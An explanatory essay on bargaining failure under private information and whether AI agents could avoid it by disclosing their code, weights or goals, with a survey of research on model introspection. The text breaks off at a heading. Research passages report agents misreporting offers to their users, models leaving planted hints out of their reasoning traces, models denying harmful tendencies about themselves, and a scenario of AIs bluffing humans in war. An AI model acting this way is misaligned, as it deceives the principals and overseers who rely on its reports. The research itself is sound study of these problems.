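# Can AI agents end bargaining failure by revealing themselves? The limits of credible self-disclosure

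## Why private information makes bargains fail

In bargaining, two or more parties look for terms, such as a price, a wage, a border or a legal settlement, that all of them would prefer to no agreement. They often fail, sometimes because no such terms exist. Economists and political scientists have puzzled more over bargains that fail even though both sides would have gained from a deal. A leading explanation since the 1980s is that each side knows something the other does not and has reason to hide it or lie about it. Programs built on AI models now negotiate with people and with each other, and some researchers think they could remove this cause of failure, because a program can open itself to inspection in ways that a person cannot.

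A party's private information, which game theorists call its type, is what it knows and the other side does not, such as its value for a good, its cost, its strength or its goals. Its reservation value is the worst price or terms it would accept. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice. A buyer who can get the rice on the open market for $2 will not pay more than $2, a seller who can sell it there for $1 will not take less than $1, and any price in between leaves both better off. An outcome is ex post efficient if, judged with everyone's private information known, no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. Leaving the rice unsold to that buyer is therefore not ex post efficient. If the sale fell through because one side did not know the other's limit, the loss is an informational inefficiency.

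### One seller, one offer

Suppose a seller has a good that costs her nothing, and a buyer values it at 10 with probability 0.7 and at 6 with probability 0.3. The seller knows these probabilities, but only the buyer knows his actual value. She names a single price, which he accepts or rejects, and there is no further bargaining.

The seller's best price is either 6 or 10, because the low-value buyer refuses anything above 6 and the high-value buyer accepts anything up to 10. At 6, both types of buyer accept, and she earns 6 for certain. At 10, only the high-value buyer accepts (a price of 9.99 would make this certain), but she earns 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, so she asks 10.

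If every worthwhile sale went through, the expected gains would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. The seller gets 7 of this and the buyer gets nothing. The remaining 1.8, about a fifth, is lost because the low-value buyer doesn't buy, even though neither side has made a mistake and both would gladly have traded at 5.

The buyer can tell the seller that his value is 6. But if saying so lowered the price, a buyer with a value of 10 would say it too, and she would sell to everyone at 6, which she already knows is worse for her than asking 10. So she ignores the claim, even when it is true.

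A second offer helps only partly. Suppose the seller may try again after a delay that halves what the deal is worth to both of them. If the buyer refuses the first price, she concludes that his value is 6 and asks 6. A high-value buyer expects this, so he accepts the first price only if it leaves him at least as much as waiting would, which is half of 10 − 6, or 2. She therefore opens at 8. Everyone trades in the end, but the delay destroys an expected 0.9 in gains. Her expected earnings also drop from 7 to 6.5, so she would rather commit to a single offer if she could.

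In this example both sides at least know that a deal is worth making, since his value is never below 6 and her cost is 0. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, point out that one fixed price is enough for full efficiency in such a case. Here, a rule that the good sells at 5 would produce a sale every time. The seller would object to that rule because 5 is less than 7. Sales fail in this example because she wants a larger share.

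### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Matters are worse when nobody can be sure that a deal is worth doing at all. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers one seller, one buyer and a single object. Each party knows its own value for the object and treats the other's as a random quantity, independent of its own, that could fall anywhere in some interval. The two intervals overlap, so the buyer's value may be higher or lower than the seller's. Each party takes part only if, knowing its own value, it expects not to lose by doing so, and no outsider puts in money. The paper proves that under these conditions no procedure, whether haggling, sealed bids or an arbiter with a formula, can be ex post efficient, that is, secure every worthwhile trade.

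The claim covers every possible procedure because of the revelation principle. For any bargaining game, one can build a procedure in which both parties report their values to a coordinator, have no reason to lie, and get the outcome the original game would have given them. It is therefore enough to examine procedures of this kind.

Ausubel and colleagues give a proof that also shows why the money falls short. The buyer pays the seller's reported cost, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Honesty is safe for both because neither one's report affects the price that person pays or receives. If his value is 0.8 and her cost is 0.3, he pays 0.3, she receives 0.8, and each gains 0.5. But the trade creates only 0.5 in total, so someone else has to supply the other 0.5. The organiser could charge both of them for taking part, but no more than the worst-placed participant would pay.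 A buyer with the lowest possible value expects to gain very little, so the fees don't cover the deficit. Every other efficient procedure that makes honesty safe gives the parties the same expected payoffs, apart from fixed fees, so it has the same problem.

In the standard case, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The worst-placed buyer and seller expect to gain nothing, so no fee can be charged. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that making every worthwhile trade happen would take an outside subsidy of 1/6, which equals the total expected gain from trade. Without a subsidy, the best possible mechanism allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Its expected gains are 9/64, which is 27/32, or just over 84%, of the full 1/6 (Schottmüller, 2023, *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*).

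A simple game reaches this best result. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the seller asks two-thirds of her cost plus 1/4, and the buyer bids two-thirds of his value plus 1/12. With a cost of 0.4 and a value of 0.6, she asks about 0.52 and he bids about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss out on a gain of 0.2. Both could work this out afterwards from the two prices. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that, with probability 7/32, both parties can tell from the offers that a worthwhile trade was available, but the rules forbid it.

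*Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any independent distributions of the buyer's and seller's values, the best feasible mechanism secures at least half of the possible gains from trade, and that for some distributions it can secure no more than half. Earlier work had placed this worst case between 0.317 and 0.736. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) reports the same constant for matching markets, which include two-party trade as a special case. Both are recent preprints.

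The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and the rule "trade at 2 if both are willing" is efficient. The impossibility returns if even a little probability is spread over the whole of both intervals. Ausubel and colleagues note that efficient trade may be possible when the two values are correlated, and that with many buyers and sellers the loss shrinks quickly, roughly in inverse proportion to the square of their number. The problem is therefore worst when two parties can trade only with each other. Even then, Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find cases of efficient trade once they drop the assumption that each party's utility is linear in money.

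Traders can sometimes capture more of the gains from trade when they know less about their own values. In Schottmüller's example, the buyer learns only whether his value is above 1/3, and the seller learns only whether her cost is below 2/3. A fixed price of 1/2 then secures 88.9% of the possible gains, more than is achievable when each trader knows their exact value or cost. Traders with less private information have less to gain by hiding it.

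### War and strikes

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) applied this logic to states. A government that does not know how willing its rival is to fight will often demand more than is safe, accepting some risk of war for a better settlement if the rival gives way. A union that cannot see a firm's profits faces a similar choice over its wage demand. A strike can test how profitable the firm is, because a more profitable firm loses more by holding out.

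Private information does not account for every war or strike. Fearon gives equal weight to another cause of war, states' inability to commit to a bargain that one of them will later want to break. *Bargaining and Strikes* (Hart 1989) starts from the finding that a firm's private information about its profits cannot by itself explain long strikes if the two sides can make offers very frequently. Hart explains long strikes by adding a small delay between offers and the possibility that the firm becomes less profitable once the strike has gone on for a while. *Why Are There Strikes?* also reviews later explanations, including that a strike may change the future strategic positions of union and firm.

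### Talk and evidence

The low-value buyer's unheeded remark is cheap talk, a statement that a speaker can freely make whether or not it is true and that the listener cannot check. Fearon shows that cheap talk fails between states for the same reason. Suppose a country announces what it would fight for before its rival decides how much to demand. The country does best to make whichever announcement would bring the smallest demand, however willing it is to fight. The rival therefore learns nothing, and the risk of war stays the same. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

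States can make their words more believable by taking actions that a less determined government would hesitate to take, such as mobilising troops. But Fearon warns that the signals that work best are often those that create a real risk of war.

Language models bargain with cheap talk much as people do. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models play buyers and sellers of groceries. One of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, graded how honest each agent was about its own reservation price, from 0 for lying to 4 for being fully helpful, with 2 for withholding information without lying. When only one agent knew both reservation prices, its average score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model. The agents still closed at least 97.5% of their deals, but this is weak evidence that they can avoid bargaining failure. The experiment always set the buyer's limit above the seller's, so a deal was worthwhile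 in every trial and the uncertainty central to the theorem never arose.

Hard evidence is proof that a party may withhold but cannot fake. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) models it by letting each player disclose a set of types that must contain the player's true type, so a player can be vague or silent but cannot lie. A buyer who could prove that his value was 6 would get an offer of 6, and the sale would go through. Once such proof is available, silence suggests that a party has something unfavorable to hide. This may set off a chain of disclosures, which economists call unraveling.

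### What a program can show

People can offer some hard evidence, such as audited accounts or a warehouse inspection, but they cannot show the other side what determines when they will walk away.

Negotiators also often act for another person or organisation, called the principal, and the reservation value that matters in a sale is usually the principal's. An AI agent's prompt, the text that instructs the model, can contain this value. In the grocery experiment each agent's limit was a line in its prompt, so anyone who read the prompt would have learned the principal's limit.

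An AI agent is a set of files, including its code, that its owner can hand over. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a program, due to Tennenholtz, for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The program compares the other player's source code with its own, cooperates if they match and defects if they do not. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program. The code is only a small part of an agent built on a language model, so the other side would also want the weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds to its input.

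The owner might prefer to keep both secret and instead supply a proof about them, for example that this program will never pay more than 6. Or the agent could hand over a copy of itself for questioning. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton imagines agents whose copies inspect one another and report back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. Each of these would be credible self-disclosure, an agent's release of hard evidence about itself. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton thought such extreme transparency was beyond the systems of the time, and offered it as an upper bound on how well advanced agents might cooperate.

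## The argument that transparent AI agents would bargain efficiently

An agent that can prove facts about itself might still prefer to keep quiet, and the main reason to expect it to speak up comes from economics. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that a seller who can prove how good her product is may gain nothing by staying silent.

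### How silence unravels

Suppose a seller's good has a quality of 10, 20, 30 or 40, each equally likely, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. The seller knows the quality and has hard evidence of it, which she can show at no cost or withhold.

If sellers of every quality stayed silent, buyers would pay the average value, 25. A seller whose good is worth 30 or 40 would do better to prove it. Buyers can work this out, so they conclude that a silent seller's good is worth 10 or 20, and they pay 15. A seller whose good is worth 20 then does better to prove it too, so buyers pay a silent seller only 10. The seller whose good is worth 10 gets 10 whether she speaks or not. Everyone can reason through these steps in advance, so they don't require several rounds of trading.

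Milgrom's proof shows that this example cannot end any other way. No seller will accept less than she could get by proving her quality, so the four types get at least 10, 20, 30 and 40. Buyers who judge correctly pay 25 on average, which is the average of those four numbers, so no type can get more than her own quality. Milgrom has to rule out one case, in which the buyer plans to ignore whatever he hears and the seller therefore tells him nothing useful. He rules it out because a buyer who ignored precise evidence would be acting against his own interest.

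Vague claims don't help the seller. In Grossman's example, buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and the label reads "at least six". They conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Grossman's result covers a seller with no competitors and no repeat customers, the case where he thinks the temptation to mislead is greatest.

Clifton explains that the same reasoning applies to war. If states assume that a rival that hides its strength is weak, the strongest state gains by revealing it, since weaker opponents will then give in without a fight. The next-strongest state then has nothing to gain from hiding, and the same is true of each weaker state in turn.

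### When unraveling stops short

Buyers must be sure that the seller has evidence to show. Milgrom's model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose instead that half the sellers of each quality can't prove it, and buyers can't tell which half. Sellers who can prove a 30 or a 40 still do so. But those who can prove only a 10 or a 20 can now stay silent and pass for sellers without proof. A silent seller's good is worth about 21.7 on average, so even a seller who could prove a 20 keeps quiet.

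Proof must also cost very little. If it cost the seller 6, a seller with a 20 would net only 14 by proving it, but could get 15 by staying silent. Grossman limits his result to claims that are easy to communicate and check, such as the weight of a diamond. His counterexample is a doctor who wants a patient to appreciate his contribution to the study of ulcers, which might take four years of medical school to explain. An AI model's weights are more like the doctor's research than the diamond. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the many available pieces of data, in which case the salesman shows him the most favorable ones.

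Finally, the proof must not reveal anything else the seller would rather hide. Clifton's example is a state that wants to prove its military strength but can't do so without exposing secret technology. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that disclosure can fail for strategic reasons like this one even when proof is free and everyone knows it is available.

### The five premises

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) cites a prominent view in political science that rational parties fail to cooperate only because of information problems or because they cannot make credible promises and threats. If that is right, agents free of both problems should reach efficient deals. DiGiovanni and Clifton think that computer systems could handle both problems much better than people. Clifton suggests that advanced AIs could let their copies inspect one another. He also suggests that they could agree on a treaty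 and jointly build a new AI whose goal is to carry it out, which he calls a "value handshake".

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that one can run the same code many times on different inputs, so the other side could test how an agent behaves without understanding how it works. *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes that agents share their valuations inside a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment that releases only agreed outputs. The enclave would then delete the information, so what an agent revealed in one deal could not hurt it in the next. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes similar hardware for inventors, because showing a buyer an invention often gives the buyer the chance to use it without paying.

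These works differ on how close such coordination is to practical use. *Conditional Recall* calls it "increasingly practical". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that having agents read each other's code has yet to find practical applications, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical.

Put together, their suggestions amount to an argument with five premises:

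1. The agent knows the relevant facts about itself, such as its reservation value, its goals and how long it would hold out.
2. It can prove these facts, and the proof binds the agent that acts. The other side inspects a disclosed artifact, meaning the code, model weights, prompt or proof that the agent hands over. It then deals with the running agent, the system that actually takes the actions, with its weights, prompt, memory and tools. The artifact has to be a reliable guide to the running agent.
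3. Checking the proof is cheap compared with what the deal is worth.
4. The agent gains from revealing the facts, and its principal allows it to.
5. Once both sides know the facts, they reach an efficient deal.

If all five hold, private information no longer causes bargains to fail.

The first three premises restate conditions that Grossman and Milgrom already needed, but an AI agent may find them harder to meet. A seller can count the apples in a box, but a system built on a language model may not be able to report its own goals.

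The fourth premise is stronger than any assumption in the apple example, because Grossman's buyers pay the seller the full value of whatever she proves. A bargainer may get much less. If the low-value buyer in the one-offer example proves his value, the sale goes through at 6, and the seller gets all of the expected gain of 1.8 that would have been lost if he had stayed silent. He therefore has no particular reason to prove his value. Grossman's seller also decides for herself what to disclose, whereas an AI agent acts for a principal who may want its limits kept secret.

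The fifth premise has no counterpart in Grossman's market, where the price follows directly from the quality. Two bargainers who know each other's limits still have to agree on how to divide the gains.

Even if the argument fails, AI agents could still bargain well, since some bargains, like the fixed-price sale at 5, need no disclosure. A more worrying possibility is that partly meeting the argument's premises would do harm. Clifton warns that small improvements in disclosure and commitment could worsen conflict even if perfect versions would end it. For example, more credible commitments might embolden an actor to commit to carrying out threats more often. He says that some internal modeling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where he works, supports this, but he gives no details.

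### Clifton's causes of conflict

Clifton's essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could substitute for human labor across much of the economy. He calls a conflict costly if its outcome is not ex post efficient. He assumes that the parties are rational, meaning that each does whatever it expects to serve its goals best, and finds three main ways they can still end up in costly conflict.

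- Private information: one side cannot or will not disclose what it knows, and the other takes a gamble, as in Fearon's account of war.
- Inability to commit: this is Fearon's other cause of war. A country that expects its rival to become much stronger may attack now, because the rival can't promise not to exploit its strength later.
- Miscoordination: each side misjudges what the other will do. Both may commit in advance to demands that turn out to be incompatible.

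He argues informally that, with a few refinements, this list is complete. An earlier theorem by Kalai and colleagues covers parties who know everything about each other. If they can make promises that depend on each other's promises, and can draw lots over things they cannot divide, they can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. That outcome is also an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by departing from it on its own. So if every equilibrium is inefficient, the parties must be unable to make such promises, be unable to draw lots, or have private information. If an efficient equilibrium exists and they still miss it, they have either settled on a worse equilibrium or misjudged each other.

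The first four premises are meant to remove private information from this list. Everything else on it threatens the fifth premise. Clifton therefore treats commitment as a separate ability that AGIs would also need, and he points out that no amount of disclosure or credibility rules out incompatible commitments. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews games in which programs can read each other's source code. It cites theoretical work that found unstable outcomes even under full transparency, and experiments in which language-model agents playing such games sometimes behaved deceptively.

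### Three reasons for doubt

Clifton then asks why AGIs might fail to disclose even though they would be better at it than people. One possible reason is strategic pressure early on. Suppose several rival AGIs are developing quickly and cannot see one another's inner workings. Each could design a more transparent successor, but its rivals might put the same time and effort into getting ahead. Such an agent could make the second premise true but chooses not to, because the fourth is false and it expects to lose more than it gains by becoming transparent.

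The necessary abilities might also arrive too late. AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can examine their own reasoning, scrutinize an opponent's inner workings or build transparent successors. Until then, Clifton thinks, they might be little better than humans at solving these problems. This possibility casts doubt on all of the first three premises, since the agent could neither learn the relevant facts about itself nor prove them, and its counterpart would struggle to check any evidence it offered.

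Clifton also suggests that there may be fundamental limits on computation. An agent's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that the only way to discover it is to simulate what the agent would do in one situation after another. This takes a lot of computation, which counts against the third premise. It may also be hard to verify that what the agent disclosed is its actual private information, which counts against the second. His example is a meeting between complex AGI civilizations in the far future, so he does not attribute these problems to immature technology.

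Clifton assigns no probabilities to any of these. The doubts about early pressure and late abilities depend on the order in which AI systems gain particular skills, and would weaken as the systems improved. A computational limit might persist, since agents could grow more complex along with the agents inspecting them. He also considers DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem that an efficient equilibrium always exists if agents can make disclosure conditional on the other side's commitments, and concludes that agents with that option would use it unless it were infeasible.

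### Goldstein on AIs and humans

Clifton is mainly concerned with AIs dealing with other AIs. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers AIs dealing with humans and concludes that information failures are especially likely in that case. The AIs he considers have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with people's.

He uses Fearon's account of war as a costly lottery. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of whatever two sides are fighting over, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 0.4. If each side believes it has a 60% chance, each expects 0.48, and an equal split still beats war. But if each believes it has a 70% chance, each expects 0.56, and no split can give both that much. Because war destroys part of what they are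 fighting over, both sides can still prefer a split to war if they disagree a little about who would win, but not if they disagree a lot.

Goldstein gives several reasons why the odds would be unusually hard to judge. Benchmark scores do not translate into chances of victory. The fighting might be over data or control of the internet, which has little precedent, and biological weapons might do nothing to a machine. Humans and AIs have no earlier wars with each other to learn from. Training produces systems that can behave surprisingly in new situations and whose plans are hard for anyone to read.

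He recognizes that this need not lead to war, since both sides might be equally unsure and agree on the odds. But he thinks they would probably disagree, because AIs and humans may analyze the same evidence in very different ways, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. Both sides would also have reason to bluff, and a bluff works better when the other side has little to check it against.

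Self-disclosure would solve only part of this problem. Hard evidence would make bluffing difficult, and an AI that wanted people to understand it could let them run copies of it in simulated contests. Goldstein recommends wargames, better measurement of AI capabilities and more research on interpreting AI systems. But even if an AI handed over all its weights, people might still learn little from them, which is a problem for the third premise. The first premise is also doubtful, because the AI may not know its chances in a kind of war that nobody has fought. And if the two sides reason differently, they could share all their evidence and still disagree about who would win, so the fifth premise could fail as well.

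People cannot open themselves to inspection in return. In a simple sale, trade can be efficient even if only one party is transparent. If everyone knows that a seller will accept $1 for her rice and the buyer names the price, he will offer $1 whenever the rice is worth more than that to him, so every worthwhile sale happens. But the seller gains nothing. An AI that disclosed everything to people it could not inspect might expect similar treatment, which would give it a reason to withhold information.

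Goldstein also argues that war could break out even if both sides had perfect information, because AI capabilities are likely to keep growing. People might refuse a settlement that suits everyone today because they expect the AIs to demand better terms once they are stronger. To prevent this, he proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow.

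## Whether an AI agent knows its own goals

The argument's first premise is that an agent knows the facts it would disclose. This was true by design for the price limits in the grocery experiment, which were in the agents' prompts. But most of what a counterpart would like to know about a bargaining agent is not in its prompt.

An agent can read and quote its instructions because they are text. Its dispositions are the tendencies that training gave it, such as how soon it gives in to pressure, or whether it keeps a promise when a better offer arrives. The weights determine these tendencies, but a model does not receive its own weights as input, so it has to infer its tendencies. An agent can also reread what its principal told it, but it must guess at anything the principal wants but left out.

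Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) show in *The Quine Test* that models pass on instructions much more easily than dispositions. They asked ten models from nine laboratories to describe themselves, put each description into another model's prompt, and compared the two models' choices on 110 questions, such as whether a nation should help its own poorest citizens first or send aid wherever the need is greatest. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, a model matched its own earlier choices at 0.979, and unrelated models matched each other at about 0.89. On average, reading another model's self-description did not bring a model's choices closer to that model's. The researchers then gave some models a written policy of about 150 words on what to prefer. Descriptions that the models wrote while following the policy raised the match by 0.185, almost as much as the policy text itself did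 (0.198).

Babu and colleagues warn that a failed transfer does not prove a description false, and that the models with a policy could see a specification when they wrote their descriptions. Similarly, a bargaining agent has a specification for its instructions but not for its dispositions.

### Predicting its own behavior

The simplest way to learn an agent's dispositions, such as how long it would hold out for a better price, would be to ask it. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models predict their own behavior. They measured how twelve models from six laboratories behaved on nine evaluations, including how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. Then they asked each model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation between prediction and behavior, where 0 means the predictions are no guide to behavior and 1 means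 they track it perfectly.

When a model saw only a description of the situation, the average correlation was 0.04. Showing it the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But the same models did just as well (0.28) when asked about "capable AI agents in general", and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better (0.35). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were drawing on a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about AI assistants. The larger frontier models showed no detectable improvement in describing themselves, although the data cannot rule out a small one. The models did have individual differences to report. On tests of whether agents follow a policy while carrying out tasks, the researchers estimate that as much as 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model.

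Earlier results had looked more promising. Binder and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations and trained a second on records of the first one's behavior. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model predicted itself more accurately than the second model did, which suggested that it had privileged access, meaning it could draw on internal information that its behavior does not reveal. Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched the probabilities it assigned to those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. They also proposed a simpler explanation for positive results, that a model predicts similar models well and is most similar to itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a test from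 the same year in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic, tested self-knowledge more directly. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) puts the detection rate at about 20%, with no false alarms on the control trials. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept and nobody tampered with its internal activity. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two. The models seem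 to have noticed something unusual without knowing what it was.

These findings can be reconciled. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes its answer to a single prompt in one pass, so training can teach it to report on that computation, which is roughly what Binder and colleagues did. But no single pass represents how often the model behaves a certain way across many situations. If Blandfort and Pawar are right, an agent's breaking point in a long negotiation is among the things it is least able to report, because it depends on how the other side behaves.

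Training an agent on records of its own behavior may help it predict what it will do. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models this way, the models got better at predicting themselves on the kind of question they had trained on. But the training also changed their behavior, so each model was partly describing how it had behaved before training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had more success with a narrower question in *Would this change your answer?*. They edited prompts, measured whether the model's behavior changed, and trained the model to predict the result. The trained models also improved on new kinds of prompt. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models did this by introspection.

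### Describing what training put there

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models can sometimes name tendencies that nobody taught them to name. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model that was trained on insecure code and could then state that the code it wrote was insecure.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) tracked such an ability as it developed. The researchers invented 100 characters, each with hidden preferences about one kind of product. One character, Gregor Samsa, gave fixed weights to the noise, price and other features of a washing machine. The researchers trained a model to choose between products on each character's behalf without showing it the weights, and asked it in a separate conversation to state them. Partway through training, the correlation between the model's choices and the hidden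 preferences was 0.82, but the correlation between its stated weights and its choices was only 0.25. After three times as much training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

For a while, the model acted on goals that it could not state. In the model family that Atkinson and colleagues studied most closely, only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, later learned to state them. Two smaller models chose well, but their reports tended somewhat to contradict their choices. The researchers think a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference in its early layers, where the parts of the model that produce descriptions can use it. When they trained only the early layers of a mid-sized model, its reports became much more accurate.

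An agent that bargains for a principal it has learned about from examples is in much the same situation as this model. It could get the principal good deals and still describe the principal's values incorrectly.

An agent may find it harder to report a tendency that appears only in special circumstances. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* cites evidence that models describe their learned behavior less well when it appears only in response to a trigger. Many dispositions that matter in bargaining, such as what an agent does when the other side threatens to leave, could be conditional in this way.

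### Stated reasons

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that a model's account of itself has some value. They asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. A second model then predicted what the first would decide in a similar case that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the second model's errors. They also helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations from other models that had reached the same decision, which is the strongest recent sign that models have privileged access to their own decision-making.

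The gap is small, and depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It went straight, citing a principle of not intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes experiments in which researchers planted hints to an answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned this in only a minority of their reasoning traces, the text they write out before answering.

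Mayne and colleagues tested a model's explanation of a decision it had just made by using it to predict the model's decisions in close variations of the same case. So an agent may be able to usefully explain why it refused the last offer, even if it cannot state the worst offer it would accept. The models they tested also had no clear reason to misreport, whereas a bargainer usually does.

### What ignorance does to silence

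*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) pointed out that a silent party may have nothing to report. Agents that do not know their own quality therefore make it easier for agents with bad news to hide it by staying silent, just as sellers without proof did in the earlier example.

Suppose that agents have reliability scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, based on how reliably they carry out a deal, and that counterparts pay each agent an amount equal to the score they expect it to have. Half of the agents know their score and can prove it. The other half do not know theirs, and counterparts cannot tell whether a silent agent knows its score. An informed agent discloses its score only if it is higher than what counterparts pay a silent agent, so informed agents with scores below some cut-off *t* stay silent.

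The cut-off has to equal the average score of all silent agents. Of every 100 agents, 50 are silent because they do not know, and they average 50. Another 0.5*t* are silent because they are hiding a low score, and they average *t*/2. The two groups balance at *t* when

50 × (50 − *t*) = 0.5*t* × *t*/2,

which gives a *t* of about 41. If 90 agents in 100 know their scores, the equation becomes 10 × (50 − *t*) = 0.9*t* × *t*/2, and the cut-off falls to about 24. Only when every agent knows its score does it fall to 0.

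In both cases about 21 or 22 of every 100 agents conceal a low score, but they can hide among 50 innocent agents in the first case and only 10 in the second. If language models know as little about their dispositions as Blandfort and Pawar found, the first case is the closer match. An agent could try to escape suspicion by claiming not to know its score, but this is cheap talk. Hard evidence can prove what an agent knows, but it is much harder to prove that an agent knows nothing.

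An agent might not stay ignorant of its goals, since its owner could test it. In the first case, an owner who secretly tested an ignorant agent could publish a good score and withhold a bad one, and would expect about 59 instead of 41. Any reliable test that cost less than the difference would be worth running. As more owners tested their agents, silence would look worse and the remaining owners would gain even more from testing, so cheap and accurate tests would restore unraveling.

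### Lies, errors and unsettled goals

An agent that misstates its goals may be lying. For example, it might claim a limit of $6 when its prompt sets the limit at $10. Hard evidence is designed for this case, because showing the prompt exposes the lie.

The agent may instead be sincerely wrong about its goals, like Atkinson and colleagues' model, whose stated weights did not match its choices. Milgrom's buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but a sincerely mistaken agent would pass that check. A counterpart would therefore need evidence about the agent's disposition itself.

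Ignorance and strategic misreporting are hard to tell apart from outside. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would do something harmful, the models' estimates were on average 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than their estimates for AI agents in general. On one evaluation, they denied such behavior almost completely when asked about themselves. Yet they gave some accurate information when asked which of two situations would more often lead them to misbehave. This suggests that the models had relevant knowledge, whether general or about themselves, that a direct question did not bring out. The researchers tried changing the models' incentives but could not fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

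In the remaining case, the agent has no settled goal to report. Suppose a principal asks an agent to rent a flat for about $900 a month, near a station if possible. The landlord offers one far from any station for $800, or one beside a station for $980. The principal has not considered either option. The agent can show the landlord its authentic instructions, but they do not contain a reservation value, because the principal has not yet formed one.

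Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* that an agent should act if one option suits every preference its principal might have, ask if each possible preference could be satisfied but no single option suits them all, and suggest the smallest permitted change to the request if no option satisfies it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to tell whether a user's stated preferences determine what to do, so an agent may present its own guess as the user's wish. *AcCoRD* (2026) tested agents with simulated users whose preferences were sometimes flexible, impossible to satisfy or not yet formed. The agents were poor at noticing when a new preference became relevant, and prompting them to reason about their uncertainty did not help.

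The obvious remedy is for the agent to consult its principal during the negotiation. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations in which an agent either had a written description of its user's preferences or could question a user, played by a language model, while negotiating. The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. But there was no significant gain in the two games where the sides divide several kinds of goods that they value differently, although knowing the user's wishes better should help most there. Agents with a user also bargained more aggressively, which may explain much of the gain in the other games.

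In 14.3% of games the agents misbehaved toward the user, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. A user who responds to a false report may mislead the agent about what he would accept. Pan and colleagues also looked for what they call preference hardening, in which an agent presents its user's mild preference to the other party as a fixed requirement. To the other party this looks like a lie about the reservation value, though the agent may only have misjudged how much the user cares.

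### Abilities can be hidden but not faked

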